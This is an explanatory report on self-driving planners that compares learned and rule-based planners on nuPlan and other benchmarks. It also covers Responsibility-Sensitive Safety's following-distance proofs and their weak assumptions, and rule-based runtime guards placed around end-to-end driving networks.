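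Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners in opposite orders. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop, while PDM-Open scored 86 in open loop and 50 to 54 in closed loop. The open-loop score may also have little to do with how the car drives. The nuPlan controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so their hybrid planner kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and let a network adjust the rest. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, although the car drove exactly the same way. When the network was allowed to adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

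### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

An early version of this hybrid, in which PDM-Closed did all the driving, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, scoring 90 overall to the runner-up's 87. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), an account of the benchmark and the challenge, concluded that learned planners needed additional processing to work in closed loop. The other leading teams combined learned paths with hand-written optimisers or collision checks.

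The result reflected badly on learned planning at the time, but the test suited PDM-Closed. Perfect perception and a detailed map removed the errors that a planner has to cope with on the road. PDM-Closed also scored its candidate paths with a function very similar to the benchmark's own scoring function. Even so, the plain Intelligent Driver Model, which had no such function, beat every learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested in closed loop. They had good grounds, at least within nuPlan, for rejecting the common claim that rule-based planners cannot generalise.

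### Learned and rule-based planners since then

Learned planners have improved a lot since 2023. The table below shows results on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, combining figures from Le Large and colleagues and from Look. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive learn by imitation, while CaRL and GIGAFLOW use reinforcement learning. The test has two versions, in which other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car by following the Intelligent Driver Model.

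| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best planner on this test | Rule-based | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | not reported | 93.8 |
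| FlowDrive with added selection rules | Combined | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Planners trained only by imitation come close to PDM-Closed when traffic repeats the recording, but fall 7 to 9 points behind when it reacts. *G2DP* (2026) lists a similar result for another learned planner, Flow Planner, which scores 90.4 in replayed traffic and 83.3 in reacting traffic. GIGAFLOW beats PDM-Closed in reacting traffic. It learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation and was trained on none of nuPlan's recordings. Sutton favours this kind of method in his essay, and GIGAFLOW's result is the best evidence in these results that a purely learned planner can beat hand-written rules.

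Combinations of planners score highest. Mosaic takes a path from both PDM-Closed and FlowDrive, rejects any that it predicts will cause a collision and picks the better of those that remain. Le Large and colleagues found that removing the collision check raised the number of at-fault collisions from 16 to 40. On interPlan's unusual scenarios, Mosaic scored 54, while neither planner scored above 45 alone. PDM-Closed did better in dense traffic and FlowDrive did better with jaywalkers. Both scored zero in scenarios with crashed cars, but Mosaic scored 30 by switching between them. However, like PDM-Closed, Mosaic chooses paths with a scoring function modelled on the benchmark's own.

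Results on other difficult scenes depend heavily on how researchers chose them. Test14-hard consists of nuPlan scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed, which helps explain why Diffusion Planner beats it there by 76 to 65 in recorded traffic. But in reacting traffic, one of Look's textbook planners scored 79 to Diffusion Planner's 69. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners in road works reconstructed from dashcam videos. PDM-Closed drove very cautiously but beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points in recorded traffic, and a combined planner did best.

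PDM-Closed is also no longer the best rule-based planner. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that replans its route as conditions change and significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. The paper also argues that some "long-tail" benchmarks partly measure the limits of PDM-Closed's fixed set of lanes. If so, a low score on them is stronger evidence against that design than against hand-written planning in general.

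### A hand-written planner on learned perception

All of these nuPlan results assume perfect perception. *Look* dropped that assumption by replacing only the planner in UniAD, the 2023 end-to-end research system, with textbook planners. These planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and estimate of the drivable area, with no detailed map. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds other cars to them.

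Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best one, which combined hybrid A\* with an optimiser, scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. Look had tuned it on a different benchmark and did not adjust it for HUGSIM. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner hit it 13 times. Overall, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot show whether planning or perception was at fault.

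The textbook planner did not help against cars that steered towards it. UniAD did not predict the swerve, and a planner that checks its path against a wrong forecast can choose a dangerous path. Hand-written planning code therefore depends on accurate predictions, whether they come from a network or from an assumption of constant speed.

UniAD is also no longer a strong baseline. On the same 436 scenarios, a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9, ahead of every textbook planner. TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7 on a different version of the simulator, although scores from different versions are only roughly comparable. Look did not test textbook planners with the newer systems' perception, so the newer systems' lead could come from better planning, better perception or both.

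## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety specifies and assumes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS starts from assumed limits on how other cars behave. For example, it assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a fixed rate, and derives how much room the car behind must keep. The hand-written planners that learning replaced relied instead on traffic forecasts, with no limit on how wrong a forecast could be.

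"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a mathematical rule because, it argues, test driving cannot supply enough evidence of safety. The paper estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and predicts that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Confirming that rate would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even a billion hours would provide only weak evidence, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing its first billion without any.

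Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident. It does not offer the stronger guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. RSS interprets the duty of care in tort law through five common-sense rules: leave room for the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, slow down where the view is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

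### The safe following distance

The first rule became a formula. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes too, perhaps more gently than the car in front. The two cars stay apart if the gap at the start is larger than

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

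- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car takes to start braking.
- a is the hardest the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car applies after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car applies.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the sum is negative, the formula sets the minimum gap to zero.

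This formula gives the 35-metre gap in the earlier braking example when *a* is zero. If the car behind can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during its one-second response, the minimum gap rises to 49 metres.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof has to show that they cannot touch before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, so if the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then until both have stopped, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the proof only needs to check those two moments.

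### The proper response

When the gap falls below d_min, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous, although the cars may still be far apart. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it must not accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The front car can keep driving normally.

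Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a control strategy. A computer can check the condition from current measurements, and if it holds at the start, following the strategy will be safe.

The proof that a car obeying the rule never hits the car in front works by induction over successive stretches of time. The car starts either standing still or at a safe distance. While the gap stays safe, there can be no collision, because the cars would have to pass through an unsafe gap first. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response. The car responds, and either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without hitting anything. Both outcomes satisfy the starting condition, so the same reasoning rules out a crash in every later stretch without any need to simulate the traffic.

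In busy traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. This works only because the proper responses never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) verifies the car-following rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof compares where the two cars would stop if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max, and shows that the rear car's stopping point never passes the front car's. While the gap is safe, the model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the limits. The result therefore covers any planner, learned or hand-written, that keeps to the limits and makes the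 proper response.

### Side distance, right of way and hidden pedestrians

Cars in neighbouring lanes are often much closer than d_min, so a following distance alone would forbid overtaking. RSS therefore adds a safe side distance, calculated in a similar way. Each car may accelerate sideways up to a limit during the response time and must then brake its sideways motion, with some space left between them. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. The required response depends on which distance was safe just before the situation became dangerous. If two cars were driving side by side and one drifted across, both must stop moving sideways. If one was following the other, the one behind must brake.

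At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. But priority does not excuse a driver who could have stopped, so a driver approaching on a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies the same kind of rule to pedestrians, with different numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing on a residential road, with a response time of half a second and limits of 2 metres per second squared on acceleration and braking. This person could set off and stop again within 50 centimetres, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius.

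Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relaxes its ordinary rules for pedestrians whom the car cannot see. Under those rules, a car passing a row of parked vehicles would have to be able to stop before crossing the path of any child who might run out. Its cameras might not detect the child until that path was 30 centimetres ahead, so it would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, even five metres away from the parked vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this too defensive. They proposed that the car is not responsible for a collision if it brakes properly once the child appears and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's.

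The resulting speed limit ensures that the car can stop within a distance equal to its sideways distance from the hiding place. At five metres, with a half-second response and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h). A car at that speed could still hit a fast enough runner, but under RSS the runner would then be responsible. This guarantee is weaker than the one for following another car, where the proof rules out a collision as long as the assumptions hold.

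### When the brakes fall short

Suppose one car follows another, both driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower has a response time of half a second, during which it may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4, and the leader brakes at no more than 8. Before braking, the follower covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second. It needs another 124 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 56. The minimum gap is therefore about 83 metres.

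If the follower is assumed to brake at a minimum of 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 83 metres and the minimum gap to about 42. This halves the gap, so developers have an incentive to assume strong braking.

Suppose the developers assumed a b_min of 6 m/s² and the following car keeps the 42-metre gap, but its worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 98 metres ahead of the follower's position when the braking began. The follower needs 139 metres to stop. It hits the leader less than a tenth of a second after the leader has stopped, while still travelling at 18 metres per second (65 km/h). The software kept the required distance and commanded the required braking. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only cars that achieve b_min.

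A higher b_max covers more of the cars on the road but requires larger gaps, which reduces how much traffic a road can carry. With no limit on the leader's braking, the follower has to treat the car in front as if it were already stationary, and the gap in this example becomes 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

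### The rule and the driver in the 2017 paper

To apply RSS, software needs perception and maps to supply the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lanes they are in and who has priority. RSS does not forecast where other road users will go, plan a route or provide a way to choose between following a lorry and overtaking it. A car can comply with RSS while driving in many different styles or while staying parked.

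The second half of the 2017 paper proposes a planner and a sensing system to fill these gaps, so the paper contains both a safety specification and one driving system that could meet it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the specification as independent of its implementation.

The planner proposed with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety chooses between instructions like those a driving instructor might give, such as overtaking a particular car on the left. Lane positions, target vehicles, speeds and levels of aggressiveness combine into only about 10,000 instructions, however far ahead the planner looks. If it searched through sequences of small accelerations instead, ten sideways and ten forward settings would give 100 options at each step and a trillion sequences after six steps. Every tenth of a second, the planner estimates the long-term value of each instruction and picks the best.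 Its designers expected machine learning to improve these estimates, for example in judging whether there is time to overtake a slow truck before an exit.

The sensing design combines cameras, a map that ordinary cars help to update, and radar and lidar. For the safety analysis, they assume three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

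6·c·p²

Here c measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. If c is 1, each subsystem can fail about once in 77,000 hours and the whole system will still meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

But if joint failures are a hundred times more common than they would be by chance, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the errors differ, because in bad weather a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that are not there. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about sensors that the RSS proof does not support.

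### Bounds instead of forecasts

The assumptions about acceleration, braking and response time form a small formal world model. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed makes a single forecast, whereas RSS with a b_max of 8 metres per second squared assumes only that a car travelling at 15 metres per second will cover at least 14 metres before it stops. This assumption holds whether the driver brakes, coasts or speeds up.

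*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS avoids modeling each vehicle by treating it as a black box and imposing a contract on it. Hasuo adds that the contract is mutual, so a car that relies on other road users to stay within the limits must do the same for them. One condition of the 2017 theorem is that the car itself never brakes harder than b_max, because the driver behind may be relying on that.

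Some parameters are safer to rely on than others. Developers can largely control ρ and a through their own software, but b_min also depends on the tyres and the road surface, and b_max is an assumption about other people's cars. Some events fall outside any reasonable bounds, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it almost instantly.

Software can check some of these assumptions during a drive. Strauss and Mitsch use their formal model to derive monitors that compare measured motion with what the model allows. Such a monitor could detect that a car is braking at 4 metres per second squared when the model requires 6. In the motorway example, though, it would detect this only during the emergency stop, when the gap was already too short.

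### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined how these assumptions hold up on real roads. The criticism came from inside the project, since Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed Weast.

The grip between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake. On a flat road the limit is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forward, so the limit becomes

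g(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at 6.9 metres per second squared on a flat road but only 5.9 on a 10% downhill slope. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the braking force on the same slope only cancels the pull of gravity, so the car cannot slow down.

A car also can't brake as hard in a bend, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. At 20 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 80 metres requires 5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can provide 7 metres per second squared in total, about 4.9 is left for braking, because the braking and sideways forces act at right angles.

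Vehicles also differ in how hard they can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise the limit, and the driver's leg strength also matters. The follower's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Two cars on the same stretch of road can also have very different grip, for example if the leader brakes on a cleared tyre track while the follower's wheels are on the ice beside it.

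The table gives some of the minimum gaps, in metres, that Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a half-second response time.

| Hardest braking by the leader | Follower brakes at 0.05 g or more | At 0.3 g or more | At 0.6 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7 g | 681.7 | 86.4 | 26.9 |
| 1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |

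No single set of parameter values is both safe in all conditions and tolerable in most of them. A car that always allowed for ice would stay almost 700 metres behind the car in front, even in summer. If it always assumed good grip instead, it would follow at 40 metres and crash on ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula misses a case in which the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². If the follower takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. The cars actually need 23.5 metres, because the follower closes in while both are still moving. With a gap of 22 metres, it would hit the leader even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. The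 2017 proof is still valid, since it assumes that the follower's braking rate (b_min) is smaller than the leader's (b_max), but software that applies the formula without checking this condition could allow a crash. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case.

For the larger problem of changing conditions, they proposed dividing a car's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is built for, into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof. One region might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. The car would switch between regions according to the weather, the map and what it had recently observed. Near freezing, for instance, it could switch to the limits for ice before crossing a bridge.

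The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around". They answer that each region's worst case can be physically tested, and that the separation shows which part of the safety argument is proof and which is probability. This is an improvement, but the perception system must also identify the region, which is difficult. If it mistakes black ice for wet tarmac, the car will rely on a valid proof whose assumptions don't hold on that road.

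### A standard for the assumptions

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard on assumptions like these, IEEE 2846, which it still lists as active. Hasuo mentions the work on this standard as a notable example of where people have advocated RSS.

For each traffic scenario it covers, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's working group materials justify this by comparing automated cars with human drivers, who learn from daily experience what to expect of others. An automated car needs such expectations too, and someone has to specify them.

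According to IEEE's working group, the standard is technology-neutral and excludes errors in perception and prediction, and compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A car could therefore satisfy the standard and still crash because it failed to detect a lorry. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on deciding which assumptions apply to a situation and finding suitable values for them.

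Work is continuing on an amendment, 2846a, which adds more scenarios and types of road user, according to a May 2026 status report (IEEE, 2026). The working group had eight voting members, including Waymo, NVIDIA, Zoox and Aurora. Waymo and NVIDIA, which both develop large learned driving models, still help decide what a safety model should assume about other drivers.

### The argument over what RSS proves

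*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (Manheim, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, brought RSS into the dispute about formal guarantees for AI. It offered driving as a practical example for people who doubted that proofs could establish anything useful about the physical world. The proposal had three layers: formally verified low-level software, engineering estimates of how often sensors fail, and RSS as the definition of safe driving. A neural network could do the driving if simpler, verified code restricted its outputs. Manheim did not claim that this would solve AI safety in general.

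The original post went too far in saying that, if other road users obeyed the rules, cars following RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called this a total misrepresentation. A road might be more slippery than the car had estimated, or the software might misread the layout of the lanes. He thought RSS proved the absence of accidents only in an extremely simplified toy world, and that the hard part was getting from that world to real roads.

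Habryka was right about that sentence, because in the motorway example the sensors measure everything correctly and the car still crashes because its tyres are worn. But Habryka also wrongly claimed that RSS did not even mention pedestrians. After Manheim pointed out the error, Habryka accepted that the 2017 paper covers them, but called the treatment extremely cursory and objected that it assumes pedestrians follow RSS too.

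Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for freak events such as lightning. The defence was that safety among many independent drivers can only mean that each one avoids causing harm, not that no harm ever occurs, because no car can prevent a reckless driver from hitting it.

Blamelessness is a reasonable standard for deciding who should pay for an accident, but it does not fully answer Habryka, who cared about whether collisions happen. How much the two standards differ depends on the rule. When one car follows another, blameless driving and collision-free driving are the same as long as the assumptions hold, but a car can drive blamelessly and still hit a child who steps out from behind a parked car.

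The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know. New kinds of vehicle keep appearing on the roads, and toddlers, deer and kangaroos are hard to predict. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under certain assumptions. Researchers would state those assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how much they reduced them. Manheim agreed and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title of the post.

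By that measure, Koopman and colleagues' small regions are an improvement. They replace one sweeping assumption about all roads with narrower ones about each kind of road, but they add the assumption that the car can tell which kind it is on.

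## Rule-based checks placed around learned drivers

The formal proof of the RSS car-following rule covers any planner that keeps to the rule's limits. Nobody can confirm by inspection that a large neural network always will, so *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposed using verified code to test each of the network's decisions while the car drives. Manheim pointed out that the code would only keep the network's actions within limits proved safe, not make it a good driver.

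### From a proposed path to a permitted command

Engineers call a component that restricts a network in this way a runtime checker, a guard or a monitor. Throughout the drive, the network repeatedly proposes a path or a set of pedal and steering commands, and the checker compares each proposal with physical limits and traffic rules. If a proposal passes, it goes to the controls unchanged. Otherwise, the checker alters it or switches to a fallback, such as a second planner or an emergency stop.

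Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, describe a checker that alters commands. They attached it to TransFuser v6, a network that learned to drive by imitation from camera, lidar and radar data, and they did not retrain the network.

The guard uses detected objects, an overhead map of the scene, radar measurements and the waypoints the network plans to follow, all of which are available from the network's normal operation. Five rules then limit the pedal command u, which ranges from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the steering command s. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed.

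For an obstacle moving in the same direction as the car, the guard requires a distance of

d_safe = v_ego²/(2·a_ego) − v_obs²/(2·a_obs) + v_ego·δ

Here v_ego and v_obs are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, a_ego and a_obs are their assumed braking rates, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act. This is the RSS formula without the allowance for accelerating during the response time. In the earlier braking example, it gives the same 35-metre minimum gap, so the guard would intervene if the network tried to hold its speed 30 metres behind the car in front.

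The guard applies this rule only to obstacles in a corridor around the planned path. A fixed box in front of the car would make it brake for vehicles parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. If the network's waypoints already steer around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard does not block the manoeuvre.

Most of the other rules convert a distance into a speed. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop at the line, then turns the difference from the current speed into a pedal limit:

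v_stop = √(2·a·d)

u ≤ (v_stop − v)/v_c

In this formula, d is the distance to the line, a is the braking rate, v is the current speed and v_c is a scaling constant. The guard keeps the limit between −1 and 1. Suppose the line is 20 m away, the car can brake at 5 m/s², and v_c is 5 m/s. The stopping speed is then 14.1 m/s. At 16 m/s, the pedal limit is −0.37, so the car must brake with at least 37% of full force. At 12 m/s, the limit is 0.43, so the car may accelerate gently.

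Finally, the guard selects the permitted command closest to the network's proposal. Each rule limits either throttle or steering, so the guard only has to bring each value within its strictest limit. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.6 and the strictest limit is −0.37, the car brakes at 0.37 and steers as the network set it. Engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

### What the guard changed in simulation

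Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, covering 17 types of rare hazard. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The guarded network drove each route three times. The researchers also ran a check on Bench2Drive, whose scenarios are familiar to the network.

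| Test | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes, success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar scenes, driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Familiar scenes, success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar scenes, driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 94.5 | 89 |

The success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly. The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for each infraction.

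In unfamiliar scenes, the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of runs to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, but that is only about four fewer crashes in 300 runs, which could easily be chance.

The improvement came with slower driving. The network alone already drove too slowly by the benchmark's standard in 72.3% of runs, and the guard raised this to 92.0%. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues explain that the guard can only slow the car, so every intervention adds time. The driving score barely moved because it penalises a stalled car much like a crashed one. They reasonably argue that benchmarks should treat stalls and crashes differently.

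The researchers took the Fail2Drive results for the network alone from the public leaderboard but ran the guarded version themselves, so differences in the set-up may account for part of the change. They also tested only one network, although they expect the guard to work with any network that provides the same information about the scene.

On the same leaderboard, PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the simulator's exact state, completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. A driver with perfect information could therefore have avoided most of the guarded network's remaining failures.

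### What developers put around their networks

Waymo's "independent onboard validation layer" checks every path that its driving software proposes. In August 2026, Waymo said the layer compares paths with traffic laws and "hard physics-based constraints", and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. But the layer is also an AI system, which uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI, so a proof about its rules would not show that it always applies them correctly. In describing the layer, Waymo does not say how often it intervenes or whether it has its own perception system.

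Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how a model trained end to end can supply the scene description that a rule-based safety layer needs. The parts of Waymo's model pass learned numerical representations to each other, and training can adjust all the parts together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo says it keeps partly to validate safety during the drive.

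NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system (2025) shows a modular stack, the older type of driving system, running in parallel with an end-to-end model. Safety guardrails send the car's controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA announced a version of this design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which the end-to-end system handles the core driving and a "classical safety stack" provides redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person must supervise it.

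In September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described the design at a Japanese industry summit. According to the event report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) from 日経ビジネス電子版 (Nikkei Business online edition), the classical stack produces one path and a reasoning stack produces another. An arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. A PwC consultant told the same summit that most developers now combine rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judging the situation.

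NVIDIA also gives a regulatory reason for these safeguards. It says AI models can match human driving behaviour, but regulators require more than performance, so Halos adds "deterministic, rule-based functions" that stay within defined bounds. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes pairing the Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks in robotaxis. At NVIDIA, learned models have taken over the main driving task, while hand-written code is now used for checking and backup.

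Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". It treats the clear rules in the traffic code as invariants, conditions that every driver must always satisfy. For subtler questions that can't be settled from the code, such as how quickly to slow down after another vehicle cuts in, Aurora relies mainly on data from expert human drivers.

Aurora's *AI Alignment* points out that engineers can write a rule like "don't depart the roadway" only if the system represents the roadway in a meaningful way, which is a practical reason to keep some explicit perception. Aurora also predicts that no system sold as "end-to-end" will be purely so in practice. That is a competitor's opinion, but Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs are consistent with it. Tesla's announcement of version 12 left open whether a separate component checks the network's output.

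### When a second planner takes over

A fallback planner can brake or steer around a hazard, but it can also make mistakes. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested a design that switches from a network to a hand-written planner when the network's path looks too risky. The network was TransFuser++, an older model related to TransFuser v6.

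Their checker builds a map of risk around vehicles, lane markings and junctions. Traffic rules change the values on the map: when an ambulance with priority approaches, for example, the checker assigns a high risk to entering the junction. It predicts other road users' paths by assuming that they keep their current speed and that vehicles also keep their steering angle. If the highest risk along the network's path exceeds 0.7, a threshold the researchers set by experiment, the second planner takes over and looks for a less risky path.

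The researchers tested 160 variations of a car or ambulance running a red light. The network alone hit the other vehicle 48 times, and the combined system hit it 5 times. It also crashed into trees or fences 7 times, all at the same junction. In these cases the fallback planner steered away from the other vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could follow.

The combined system also had advantages that a real car would not have. It ran slower than real time, and the simulator gave it other vehicles' lanes and exact speeds and identified which were ambulances.

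Janssen and colleagues also ran the newer TransFuser v6 without a checker. Its only crashes were 8 collisions with the other vehicle, so it crashed less often overall than the older network did with a checker and a fallback planner. This supports Sutton's view that better learning can make hand-built additions unnecessary. But adding a guard to TransFuser v6 still reduced collisions on Fail2Drive, so rule-based checks were not redundant.

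### Whether a strict gate leaves room to drive

A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* doubted that verified code could restrict a network in the way Manheim proposed. They thought the code would either limit the outputs so much that the car could not drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe.

Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal and that some problems remained unsolved, but thought RSS made it manageable. Right-of-way rules are simple once the car recognises that they apply, and a safe lane change depends on a short formula for distance. A car that stays in its lane mostly needs a limit on its speed. RSS's rule that a car must avoid any accident it can is harder to enforce, but the guarantee that the car is not at fault does not generally depend on that rule.

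For car-following, the formal proof supports Manheim, because a gate can enforce a strict minimum gap and still leave the planner plenty of freedom while the gap is safe. City driving is harder. The car could still drive with Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard, but the guard lowered its success rate by one point in familiar Fail2Drive scenes and by about four on Bench2Drive. They derived the guard's limits from physical formulas but did not formally prove that the whole guard was safe. Their experiment therefore shows that a fairly strict gate can be practical, but not whether a formally proved one would be.

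A gate also cannot produce a good path when the network generates only bad ones. In one Fail2Drive scene, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane. The guard prevented a collision by stopping the car, but the run timed out.

Stopping can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. They add that the main driving system has to anticipate the guard's reactions. It may have to give up a manoeuvre it has correctly judged safe because that would trigger emergency braking.

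Simplifying the task can make a strict gate more practical. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, away from pedestrians and other vehicles. Similarly, if an unmanned aircraft is safe anywhere within a defined area, a conventional navigation system can check its position and an override can turn it back. Neither needs learned perception to enforce the safety rule, though a robotaxi on public roads usually does.

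### When the checker and the driver share a mistake

A verified checker can approve a dangerous path if its description of the scene is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that engineers can build a highly reliable checker with traditional methods, but that it will still depend on learned perception for its model of the road, and nobody can guarantee that the model is accurate.

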